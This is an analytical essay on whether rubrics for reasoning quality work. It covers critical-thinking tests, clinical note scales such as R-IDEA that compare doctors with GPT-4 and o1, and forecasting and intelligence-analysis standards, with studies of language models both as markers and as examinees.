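| 7. Are separate lines of argument kept apart? | Wrong structure | not counted | not counted |
| 8. Are there contradictions? | Arguments with one | 0.3% | 2.0% |

One conclusion in the class exercise was that cities should never subsidise sports stadiums but should help with the roads and parking around them. This conclusion has two parts, and a student who argued only against subsidies gave no reason for the second. The fourth and sixth rows together show that students failed to support about half of all parts, 48 per cent in the projects and 53 per cent in class. They seldom wrote anything unclear or contradictory.

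The fifth and seventh questions depend on each other. "You walk to work" is a reason to carry an umbrella only when combined with "It will rain", so a marker has to work out which premises belong together before calling any of them irrelevant. A judge that scores a trace one sentence at a time can't do this.

Hoffmann and Catrambone chose criteria partly by how often people violate them, to keep the list short enough to use. That is a good way to design a checklist for students, but it means the checklist reflects the mistakes students make.

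### Is there a general skill to test?

The philosopher John McPeck argued in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that no test of general critical thinking could work, because there is no such skill. He reasoned that thinking is always about some subject, and that its standards come from that subject. A principle that is sound in law or business might be a fallacy in science. He wanted schools to drop separate courses in reasoning and teach each discipline more critically.

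Possin replies that by this logic nobody learns to tie shoes in general, only leather shoes, tennis shoes and brown shoes. Some forms of argument are also valid in any subject, including physics and law. One example is "If he had walked through the garden, his shoes would be muddy, and they are clean, so he didn't."

Govier replies in *Is a Theory of Argument Possible* by separating three versions of McPeck's thesis. The weakest is that judging premises takes knowledge of the subject, which nobody denies. A stronger version is that only people in a field can judge some of its inferences, and Govier thinks this may be right. The strongest is that every standard belongs to some discipline, so an analogy can be good by the standards of psychology but not good in general. McPeck needs the strongest version to rule out general courses in critical thinking, and Govier finds no adequate argument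 for it. What we think about needn't belong to a single discipline (whether to give up smoking is a question for both medicine and ethics), and different disciplines may share standards.

The tests support the middle position. In one Watson-Glaser item, labour unions join a town's Chamber of Commerce and work well with its members. The answer key gives "insufficient data" for the statement that some members came to regret inviting the unions. Possin thinks that anyone who knows how business owners usually feel about unions would call the statement likely. The inference is simple, but its strength depends on what the reader knows about the world.

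A leading language model is trained on extensive text from almost every field, so McPeck's objection may be a bigger problem for someone grading its work with a general rubric than for the model.

### Models as markers

Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, had seven graduate students score 500 argumentative essays by American school students. They used five levels for each of six subskills, including evaluating evidence, using counterarguments and avoiding fallacies. The first four coders practised on sets of ten essays. On the second set, their agreement ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and counts small disagreements less than large ones. Agreement was perfect on combining sources, where the lower levels depend on counting citations, and lowest on telling facts from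 opinions, because the coders didn't have the material the students had read. This is a small piece of evidence for at least the weakest of Govier's three claims.

Models then marked the same essays.

| Marker | Exact matches with the human score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the rubric | 54% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 with the rubric and three scored examples | 53% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on human scores, with the rubric | 60% | 0.61 |
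| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on human scores, without the descriptions of levels | 59% | 0.60 |

The small trained model beat the much larger GPT-5, and removing the descriptions of what each level meant barely changed its results. It had apparently learned to mark from the scored essays and relied little on the rubric. On evaluating evidence, the subskill closest to sufficiency, it matched the human score about 78 per cent of the time, but its alpha was only 0.23. It gave every essay the same level, which the human coders had given to 73 per cent of them.

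Models grade better when they only have to recognise arguments from a list. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gave a model a numbered list of valid arguments and asked which of them appeared in each student's essay. The model agreed with human graders 94.7 per cent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.76. But such a list is close to an answer key, and someone had to decide beforehand which arguments were valid.

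*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports the most favourable result, on tasks that require students to reason critically about what they find online. Replacing one human rater with a model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria, some specific to economics or medicine. The models also tended to agree with one another more than the human raters did, but this may not mean they are accurate, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. The researchers still recommend human review and checking the model against human ratings for each task and criterion.

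*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found that five models marked university essays consistently but agreed poorly with expert raters. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a comparison on psychology essays in which the machine was too lenient with weak work and too harsh with strong work. Both errors narrow the gap between the marks for good and bad reasoning, so the marks understate the difference they are meant to measure.

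### Models as students

*A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) gave the Ennis-Weir test to an early reasoning model. The researchers chose the test partly because it is openly accessible and widely used. This is a drawback when testing a language model, because the model may have been trained on the test, its marking guide and other people's answers.

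Mistakes in the Watson-Glaser could help detect this. A model that reasons well will lose a mark for rejecting the claim that 52 classes of at least 10 pupils make 550. If a model accepts the claim, it has either miscalculated or remembered the key. A tester could also change the item to 47 classes and "at least 500 pupils", and correct the key. Those classes guarantee only 470 pupils, so a model that repeated the old answer would lose the mark.

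Even if a model has never seen a test, its score may not measure the same thing as a student's. When Stephen Norris and Ruth King developed a test on judging the reliability of observations, they interviewed about 100 students about why they chose their answers. They then revised the questions until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong ones from bad thinking. This is unusually good evidence that the test is valid, but only for teenagers. Getting the same evidence for a model would require asking it how it reached its answers, and its explanation might not match how it actually reached them.

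Rubrics can also stop separating good work from bad. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers score six essays by Korean students and 24 by four models, using 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models averaged 18.35 points higher. They received the maximum score in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of 72 for register (suiting the style to the occasion). Creativity and natural phrasing, on which students came first or tied for first, still separated the writers, but the readers agreed only weakly about them. Six student essays are too few to establish the size of the gap. The maximum scores are a clearer problem, because a criterion on which every model gets full marks can't show which model is better.

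The same could happen with standards of argument. Hoffmann and Catrambone's students often forgot half of a conclusion, so a teacher learns a lot by checking for this. A model that habitually covers every part of a question would pass the check each time, and its mistakes would be elsewhere, perhaps in a source that doesn't exist or a confidently stated step that no student would attempt. The eight questions would still be worth asking, but the percentages and any additions to the list would have to come from models' arguments. Hoffmann's method of marking several hundred arguments and adding a criterion whenever the list didn't cover a fault would work for this too.

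### Practice in reconstructing arguments

Critical-thinking courses also teach students to reconstruct arguments by writing out the conclusion and the premises, including the unstated ones. Ryu and colleagues used this exercise to create training data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and other models. A program translated each reconstruction into logical formulas, checked that the premises entailed the conclusion, and deleted any premise the proof didn't need. A judge model then checked that the reconstruction was accurate, complete and free of padding, and sent it back if it wasn't. On average, 41 per cent of a reconstruction's premises were unstated in the original argument.

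The logical check is weaker than it sounds, because non-deductive arguments can pass it using Groarke's method of adding a premise that links the reasons to the conclusion. The quality of the data therefore depends mostly on the judge model, which agreed with a human expert on 89 per cent of 120 comparisons.

Ryu and colleagues trained small models on these reconstructions, then on each of seven tasks. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved most at judging legal arguments, where its F1 rose from 54.7 to 62.9. Its accuracy on a test of logical reading rose by only one point. Two older, simpler sets of reconstructions also raised the legal score above 61, so most of that gain came from practising reconstruction in general rather than from this particular set.

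Practice on general debates helped with law, which bears on McPeck's dispute, but these models had also trained on the legal task itself. When the researchers skipped that step with two other models, one's legal score rose from 60.2 to 61.7 and the other's fell from 65.4 to 61.8. General practice seems to have helped most when the model was also trained on the subject, which roughly fits Govier's middle position.

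Training on reconstructions of fallacious arguments made the models worse at the test tasks, so the researchers left those examples out. They attribute the drop to the tasks, whose arguments are mostly designed to be free of fallacies. Possin similarly criticizes the Watson-Glaser test for never asking anyone to spot an informal fallacy. A higher score on these tasks or on the Watson-Glaser is therefore weak evidence that a model or a person would notice one.

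## Marking clinical reasoning: doctors and language models on one scale

McPeck wanted each discipline to judge reasoning by its own standards, and medicine has long done so. A hospital doctor who admits a patient writes a note on what is probably wrong and why, and senior doctors mark such notes to teach trainees. Researchers have used one of the scales for marking these notes, Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), to score doctors and language models on the same cases.

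### Ten points for a hospital note

*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) introduced R-IDEA as an improvement on an older tool, IDEA. IDEA stands for the parts of a good note: an interpretive summary of the patient's problem, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of possible causes), an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives, also with reasons. IDEA did not describe what each score should look like, and its markers agreed only moderately. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, as between 0.53 and 0.64. R-IDEA ties each point to something a marker can find in the note, and three markers using it reached 0.84.

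Suppose a 67-year-old woman has a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lung, and three doctors write invented notes about her.

- **Full:** "She had a hip replacement three weeks ago and has had acute breathlessness and pleuritic chest pain for two days. The likeliest cause is a pulmonary embolism, because her left calf is swollen and her heart rate is 118. Pneumonia is less likely, because she has no fever and her chest X-ray is clear."
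- **Terse:** "Two days of acute breathlessness and pleuritic pain, three weeks after a hip replacement. Pulmonary embolism until a scan proves otherwise."
- **Mistaken:** The same first sentence as the full note, then "The likeliest cause is pneumonia, because her oxygen is low and her heart rate is 118. Pulmonary embolism is less likely, because her blood pressure is normal and she is not coughing up blood."

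(Pleuritic pain is sharp and gets worse with each breath.)

| Component | What earns the points | Full | Terse | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary, 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis, 0–2 | 2 for an explicit, ranked list; 1 if the list or the ranking is only implied | 2 | 0 | 2 |
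| Explanation of the leading diagnosis, 0–2 | One point per objective finding, up to two | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternatives explained, 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The terse note gives the right diagnosis but scores below 6, the score at which Schaye and colleagues call a note high-quality. Even if a lenient marker counted the hip replacement as a reason for the diagnosis, the note would score only 5. The mistaken note gets full marks. Its findings are true, but plenty of people with an embolism have normal blood pressure and don't cough up blood, so these findings hardly count against one. A marker using the scale counts findings without asking how strongly each one supports the diagnosis, and so doesn't test what Govier calls sufficiency.

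Schaye and colleagues knew about this limit. They marked notes without the patients' full records, so they judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning but not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected a supervising doctor to judge both.

The scale is still useful for trainees. At a New York hospital, 252 notes by 30 trainees averaged 5.75, and only 53 per cent reached 6. They averaged 3.37 out of 4 for summaries but 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives, so a supervisor can see that explaining alternatives is the skill to teach next.

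### GPT-4 against 39 doctors

Stephanie Cabral, Adam Rodman and colleagues in Boston ran an early study that graded doctors and a language model on the same scale. Mitchell (2024) describes the design in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*. The team recruited 21 attending physicians and 18 residents, who were still in training. Each doctor worked through one of 20 teaching cases in four stages: the first complaint, a review of symptoms, the physical examination and the test results. At each stage the doctor listed possible diagnoses and justified them. GPT-4 received the same instructions and did all 20 cases.

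The scores in the table come from Healio's *Q&A* (2024), an interview with Rodman, and the error rates come from MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*.

| | Median R-IDEA score | Middle half of scores | Estimated chance of 8 or more | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 9–10 | 99% | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 6–10 | 76% | 12.5% |
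| Residents | 8 | 4–9 | 56% | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest scores and made the fewest errors. The counts behind these percentages are small, with errors in roughly 11 of 80 responses for GPT-4, 10 of 80 for the attendings and 2 of 72 for the residents. Longer responses also have more room for errors. But a scale of reasoning quality should penalise incorrect reasoning, and here the groups with higher scores made more errors.

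Diagnostic accuracy was similar in all three groups, so GPT-4's lead on R-IDEA reflected how completely it wrote up its reasons. Rodman told Healio that its errors were minor and that its answers were "a bit unfocused, sometimes overly general". R-IDEA has no deduction for either fault.

A smaller study, *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, found a median score of 8.0 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for ten residents, but GPT-4 without extra training did not score significantly higher than the residents. The study counted scores of 7 or more as "high", whereas Cabral's team used a threshold of 8 and Schaye's used 6, so the percentages of high scores in these papers are not comparable.

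### A near-perfect score for o1-preview

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model got a perfect 10 on 78 of 80 responses. GPT-4 had done so on 47 of 80, attending physicians on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72.

The comparison is partly indirect, because the figures for GPT-4 and the doctors came from the earlier study, as the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) explains. Two doctors who were not among Cabral's co-authors marked the new responses, so more generous marking could explain some of the gap. They agreed on 79 of the 80 responses, but almost every response got full marks, so their agreement is weak evidence that they marked consistently.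 Brodeur and colleagues describe no blinding for this part, and all the new responses came from one model anyway. The prompt also asked for a problem representation, a prioritised differential and a justification, which nearly match the scale's headings.

Brodeur and colleagues also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider. Given only the first complaint, o1-preview named a median of 92 per cent of them, not significantly more than GPT-4 or either group of doctors. The groups differed sharply on R-IDEA but not on this measure, which is closer to patient safety.

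In another part of the study, the markers were blind. The full version of o1 and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients, at three points in their care. The researchers reduced every answer to a list of diagnoses in standard wording. When asked whether a person or a model had written each list, one marker said "can't tell" for 84 per cent of the lists and the other for 94 per cent.

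| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The markers saw no prose, so good writing cannot explain o1's lead here. The lead is also much smaller than on R-IDEA, where 98 per cent of o1-preview's responses were perfect, compared with 35 per cent of the attendings'. This kind of blinding isn't possible for R-IDEA, because the marker has to read the prose, which can reveal who wrote it.

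### Machines as markers

Doctors' time is expensive, so Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained a model called PrecepTron to mark as doctors do. On Cabral's cases, two doctors agreed on 77 per cent of R-IDEA scores. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the doctors on 82 per cent without special training, but on other clinical rubrics its marks and those of other leading models were often far from the doctors'. PrecepTron also reproduced GPT-4's lead over the attendings. This is evidence that the marking is repeatable, but not that it measures reasoning, because PrecepTron learned from doctors' marks in these same studies.

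Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to mark an experiment that would have taken doctors far too long. They showed GPT-5 only the beginning of each case. On four diagnostic cases, scored with a 19-point rubric that gives credit for findings for and against each diagnosis, GPT-5 reached at least 80 per cent of the maximum after reading 50 tokens, or about 40 words. PrecepTron matched doctors on only 61 per cent of scores with this rubric, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, GPT-5 cannot have earned those points by weighing later findings, because it had not seen them. On a different set of difficult published cases, it put the right diagnosis first only 12 per cent of the time after reading the same amount of text. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses.

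Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested how well models decide what to ask, which teaching cases usually leave out. They gave 32 models 20 invented patients with blood cancers. The models had to request information one item at a time over three rounds, then commit to a diagnosis and a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 of the models on an adapted R-IDEA scale.

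The traces averaged 8.2 out of 10, and 91 per cent of them scored at least 6, but average accuracy across all 32 models was 56 per cent. In the last round the models requested only 26 per cent of the available information, compared with 57 per cent in each of the first two, and many never looked at the genetic results that treatment depended on. Yet most models had slightly higher R-IDEA scores in the last round than in the first. A marker can see whether a trace explains the findings it includes, but may not notice that the model failed to request a relevant test.

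Models with better-scoring traces tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 across models, so the abstract overstates the case when it calls the scores "decorrelated from accuracy". Accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.69, with the share of available information that a model requested. Braitsch and colleagues applied a scale meant for finished notes to traces, which are partly searches. A Claude model marking the traces gave its highest average score to another Claude model. The researchers checked 50 of the marks by hand.

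### What experts leave out

In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked doctoral students in physics and undergraduates to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped them by the objects involved, such as inclined planes or springs, while the doctoral students grouped them by the principle that would solve them, such as conservation of energy. Part of an expert's skill is seeing what kind of problem it is, before there are any steps to write down. R-IDEA's summary points partly reward this skill, but trainees already get most of them.

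Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can say a thought aloud fairly accurately while it is in short-term memory. If a researcher also asks for reasons, the speaker has to produce links that may not have been in mind, and this changes the thinking. Recognition is fast and leaves little to report. A doctor who recognised the embolism at a glance would say almost nothing while thinking aloud, and would have to put together the reasons in the full note afterwards. A model's trace is more like thinking aloud than a hospital note is, since the model writes it before answering. But Ericsson and Simon's argument depends on how human memory works, so it doesn't justify treating a trace as faithful.

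Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen traced how medical knowledge changes with practice. As *Expertise in clinical pathology* summarises their theory, students begin by reasoning in long chains of small steps through the biology of a disease. With repeated use, they skip the intermediate steps and go straight from symptom to diagnosis, a change called encapsulation. Later they store the whole pattern of a disease, with its usual causes and consequences, as an "illness script". One result is the *intermediate effect*, which *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes in its original form, where students recalled more of a case than experts did. Students partway through training also tend to write fuller explanations.

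The terse note suggests that a scale that awards points for spelled-out findings could rank a good student above a senior doctor. In Cabral's study, however, the attendings scored higher than the residents. One likely reason is that everyone had instructions to justify their diagnoses. *'Tell me what you know'* points out that experienced people unpack their compressed knowledge when asked to explain it. R-IDEA also stops counting at two findings and gives a point for compact terms such as "volume overload". The risk of misranking is greater when a researcher compares notes that busy doctors wrote for colleagues with answers a model wrote on request.

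Brevity doesn't prove expertise either. In *Expertise in Clinical Psychology*, experienced therapists recalled fewer statements from a case of social phobia than trainee therapists did, but their diagnoses were no better than those of intermediate students. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* describes a marking method by the medical educator Georges Bordage that sorts accounts of a case into reduced, scattered, elaborated and compiled. Reduced and compiled accounts are both short, the first because the writer has little to say and the second because the writer has organised the case well.

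Length is an even weaker guide to skill in a language model. A student writes out small steps because she still needs them, while a model may write them because its training and instructions favour full answers. GPT-4 in Cabral's study looks like the fluent intermediate, with the top marks, ordinary accuracy and more errors than the residents. The o1 model doesn't fit that description, because it also beat the doctors when the markers saw only lists. Both models beat the doctors on R-IDEA, so the scale alone could not have shown this difference. A fairer trial would have doctors and models each write a two-line note and a full note on the same cases. If a model's lead disappeared in the short notes, the lead would have come mostly from the writing.

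Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, try to correct several of these faults. They score factual accuracy separately, flag dangerous errors, and credit an unusual route if it covers the same necessary decisions. They deduct marks for padding, but not for extra explanation that clarifies uncertainty or safety. They also warn that a high score is not evidence of faithfulness. The mistaken note would do badly on this rubric, provided a clinician had first written down which findings mattered in the case. Nobody has yet tested how well markers using it agree.

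### Scoring by agreement with a panel

The script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues developed for medical students, requires no written explanations. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information, and asks how the information changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A doctor with compressed knowledge therefore loses no marks for being unable or unwilling to write out the steps.

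A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and no single answer is treated as the right one. An answer's score is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose the hypothesis is a pulmonary embolism and the new information is that an ultrasound of the legs found no clot. Six of ten panellists answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0. A candidate then gets 1 point for −1, half a point for −2, about 0.17 for 0, and nothing for a positive answer.

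*Medmarks* (2026) describes a public set of 750 such questions, which Liam McCoy and colleagues collected from ten international sources. According to *ER-Reason* (2025), the four leading models that McCoy's team first tested consistently scored below expert clinicians. The preprint on o1-preview's near-perfect R-IDEA scores had appeared only months earlier. Those models are now old, but the contrast suggests that a model can look better or worse than a doctor depending on the instrument.

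Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Bordage argued in 2013 that the test treats disagreement among panellists as legitimate, although some of it is bound to be error, and that candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale. If the evidence on leg ultrasounds supported −2, the three panellists who chose it would be right, but a candidate who agreed with them would still lose half a point. A model that weighed the evidence better than most doctors would lose marks throughout the test, and nobody could tell its results from those of a model slightly worse than the doctors.

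Small panels make this worse. *ER-Reason* used a panel of three emergency physicians because of the work involved. Under the traditional scoring rule, if three panellists give three different answers, each answer gets full credit.

One alternative is to keep the format but replace the panel's votes with an answer key. *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* used a 72-question test of this kind, with one correct answer per question. This works only where someone can establish the correct answer. Brodeur and colleagues could do so for five primary-care cases because an expert panel had used published research to derive the probability of disease before and after a test. On those cases, o1-preview came slightly closer to the reference values than GPT-4 overall, and the estimates of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants varied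 much more widely than either model's.

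## Forecasts and intelligence reports: reasoning standards compared with outcomes

In the five primary-care cases, researchers could compare an estimate with published rates of disease. They have no such figures for the chance that a government will fall by June, but they can see in June whether it fell. They can therefore score a forecaster's written reasoning and the forecast separately, then check whether forecasters who score well on reasoning also score well on their forecasts.

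### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent.

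Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they really think. If it rains on 70 per cent of such days, saying 70 per cent gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 100 per cent gives 0.30. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record of forecasting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Forecasters therefore have to be compared on the same questions, and on many of them. In 2019 one tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. North Korea fired only short-range missiles in that period, then tested a medium-range one on 2 October. A forecaster who had given a launch an 80 per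 cent chance got a very poor score, although the test came only two days after the deadline.

### What accurate forecasters write

One forecaster answered the missile question by arguing that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that North Korea had last launched such a missile in 2017. The second used a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such events happen (the base rate).

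Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tested whether people who write like the second forecaster are more accurate. They used data from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. One data set had 27,507 rationales written in 2019 by 485 paid online workers. The other had 69,263 rationales from the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2010 to 2015 and included "superforecasters", whom its organisers had picked for their accuracy in earlier years.

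The researchers used software to score the rationales. They trained a classifier on 200 examples to detect comparison classes, and it learned to rely on words such as "last", "average" and "year". Another program scored *integrative complexity* from 1, for one-sided, right-or-wrong reasoning, to 7, for explicitly working out how competing considerations fit together. It also separately scored *dialectical* complexity, which comes from weighing opposing views, and *elaborative* complexity, which comes from giving multiple reasons for the same view. The table shows how strongly forecasters' average scores correlated with their accuracy.

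| Feature of the rationales | 2019 | 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The first three features predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did in both data sets, but elaborative complexity did not. These results give some support to Johnson's view that an arguer should deal with objections, but little support for giving credit to every extra reason on the same side.

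These correlations are modest. Even the highest, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. They also describe averages over many rationales by the same person, which are much easier to judge than a single argument. Given one rationale from a superforecaster team and one from an ordinary trained team, a model using all the features would pick out the superforecasters' about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

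The classifier's crudeness may explain part of this weakness, since its scores correlated at only 0.52 with human ratings. But its scores were more closely related to accuracy than the forecasters' own reports were. In the final year, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated at 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the classifier's scores.

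Tentative words were associated with greater accuracy in 2019 but not in the earlier tournaments, where training made forecasters both more accurate and less tentative. A forecaster who has already written "30 per cent" doesn't need to add "perhaps". Neither result supports TRACE's general rule of marking down hedges.

### Marking people on their reasoning or on their results

Mentioning base rates may be a result of forecasting skill rather than a cause of it, in which case getting other forecasters to mention them won't help much. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, and his colleagues ran a relevant experiment in 2014 and 2015. They gave volunteers the same 90 minutes of training, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes or both.

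Forecasters in the process group received a score out of 100. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated the written rationales for usefulness and for how well they applied the training. The outcome group received only Brier scores, and the hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

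| Answerable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | Readers who changed their forecast after seeing a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The process group forecast worst, and its disadvantage grew over the season. The gap between individual forecasters was much smaller, and it wasn't significant on one of the two measures of accuracy. The result is still surprising because the team had chosen the process measures for their link with accuracy. In Karvetski and colleagues' analysis of the project, holding forecasters accountable for their process added about 21 words to a rationale, compared with 16 for training, and increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training did. But it improved accuracy only about half as much.

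One explanation is that people learned to show the signs of good forecasting without actually forecasting well. Another is that the outcome group could learn from regular accuracy scores, while the process group saw how events turned out but didn't get its Brier scores until the season ended. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it tested only one way of scoring process.

Scoring people on their reasoning process made them better at passing on what they knew, though not at forecasting. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading the process group's rationales, and about 85 per cent of such changes were improvements, whichever group the writer was in.

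### The US intelligence standards

Intelligence agencies also judge their analysts largely on process. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out nine standards of "tradecraft". Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, and assess alternatives. They should also address what matters to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier reports, make accurate judgements, and use visuals where these help. Much of this would be familiar to an informal logician, but the directive also asks analysts to name indicators that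 would change their judgement if observed, and it ties Toulmin's qualifiers, such as "likely", to numbers.

| Wording | Alternative wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
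| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who writes "likely" has therefore made a claim that someone can later check, at least over many reports. The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

A reviewer usually can't know yet whether a judgement is accurate, so ODNI's rating scale grades judgements as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, and gives conditioned judgements fewer points than unconditioned ones. An analyst who writes "an attack is likely if the talks fail" could lose marks for a condition that the evidence requires. Models lost marks in the same way when they qualified their moral verdicts.

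### Can reviewers apply the standards?

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the directive: that different reviewers can apply its standards consistently, that high marks indicate good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. They tested the first two with postgraduates in London, who used a slightly simplified version of ODNI's scale to grade reports about invented intelligence problems.

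In one experiment, 41 students marked reports after reading the scale for half an hour, and their agreement was poor (intraclass correlation 0.29). In another, 36 students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on marks for a practice report, and their agreement was higher, at 0.61. Their marks also correlated better with those of more experienced assessors, at 0.61 compared with 0.29 in the first experiment. But students who had practised together then marked the same report, so their discussion may partly explain their agreement. The agreement figure is also based on only ten reports.

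A later test in Melbourne gives firmer figures. Fifteen people who had marked essays before trained for two hours, then each marked the same 64 reports over four days.

| Number of reviewers averaged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single reviewer's mark is therefore nearly useless for comparing reports, while the average of several is fairly dependable. Dropping the standard on visuals raised the reliability figure for three reviewers to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of reviewers. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but not faults in the scale itself, and the reviewers complained of several. They felt they had to give credit for headings and for any evidence, however weak. One said a report had scored very well without addressing the question.

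None of this tests the third assumption, that analysts who follow the standards will be more accurate. According to Marcoci and colleagues, Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, called this "a massive institutional bet". National Intelligence University (2024) makes a more modest claim, that the standards improve the weakest analysis, if not the best. This is plausible, since a report that names its sources and alternatives has at least avoided some common failures. But the forecasting experiment gives reason to doubt that pushing analysts to score ever higher on such a scale would keep improving their judgement.

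### When to trust a judgement without an argument

Some people judge well but can't explain how. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds by recognising the kind of fire they faced. Another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, had spent decades documenting how confident intuitions go wrong. In 2009 they published a joint article on when to trust an expert's intuition, and found that they mostly agreed.

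Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with good feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as when a poker player who has learned the odds loses a hand. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel equally sure whether or not they have learned any real regularities.

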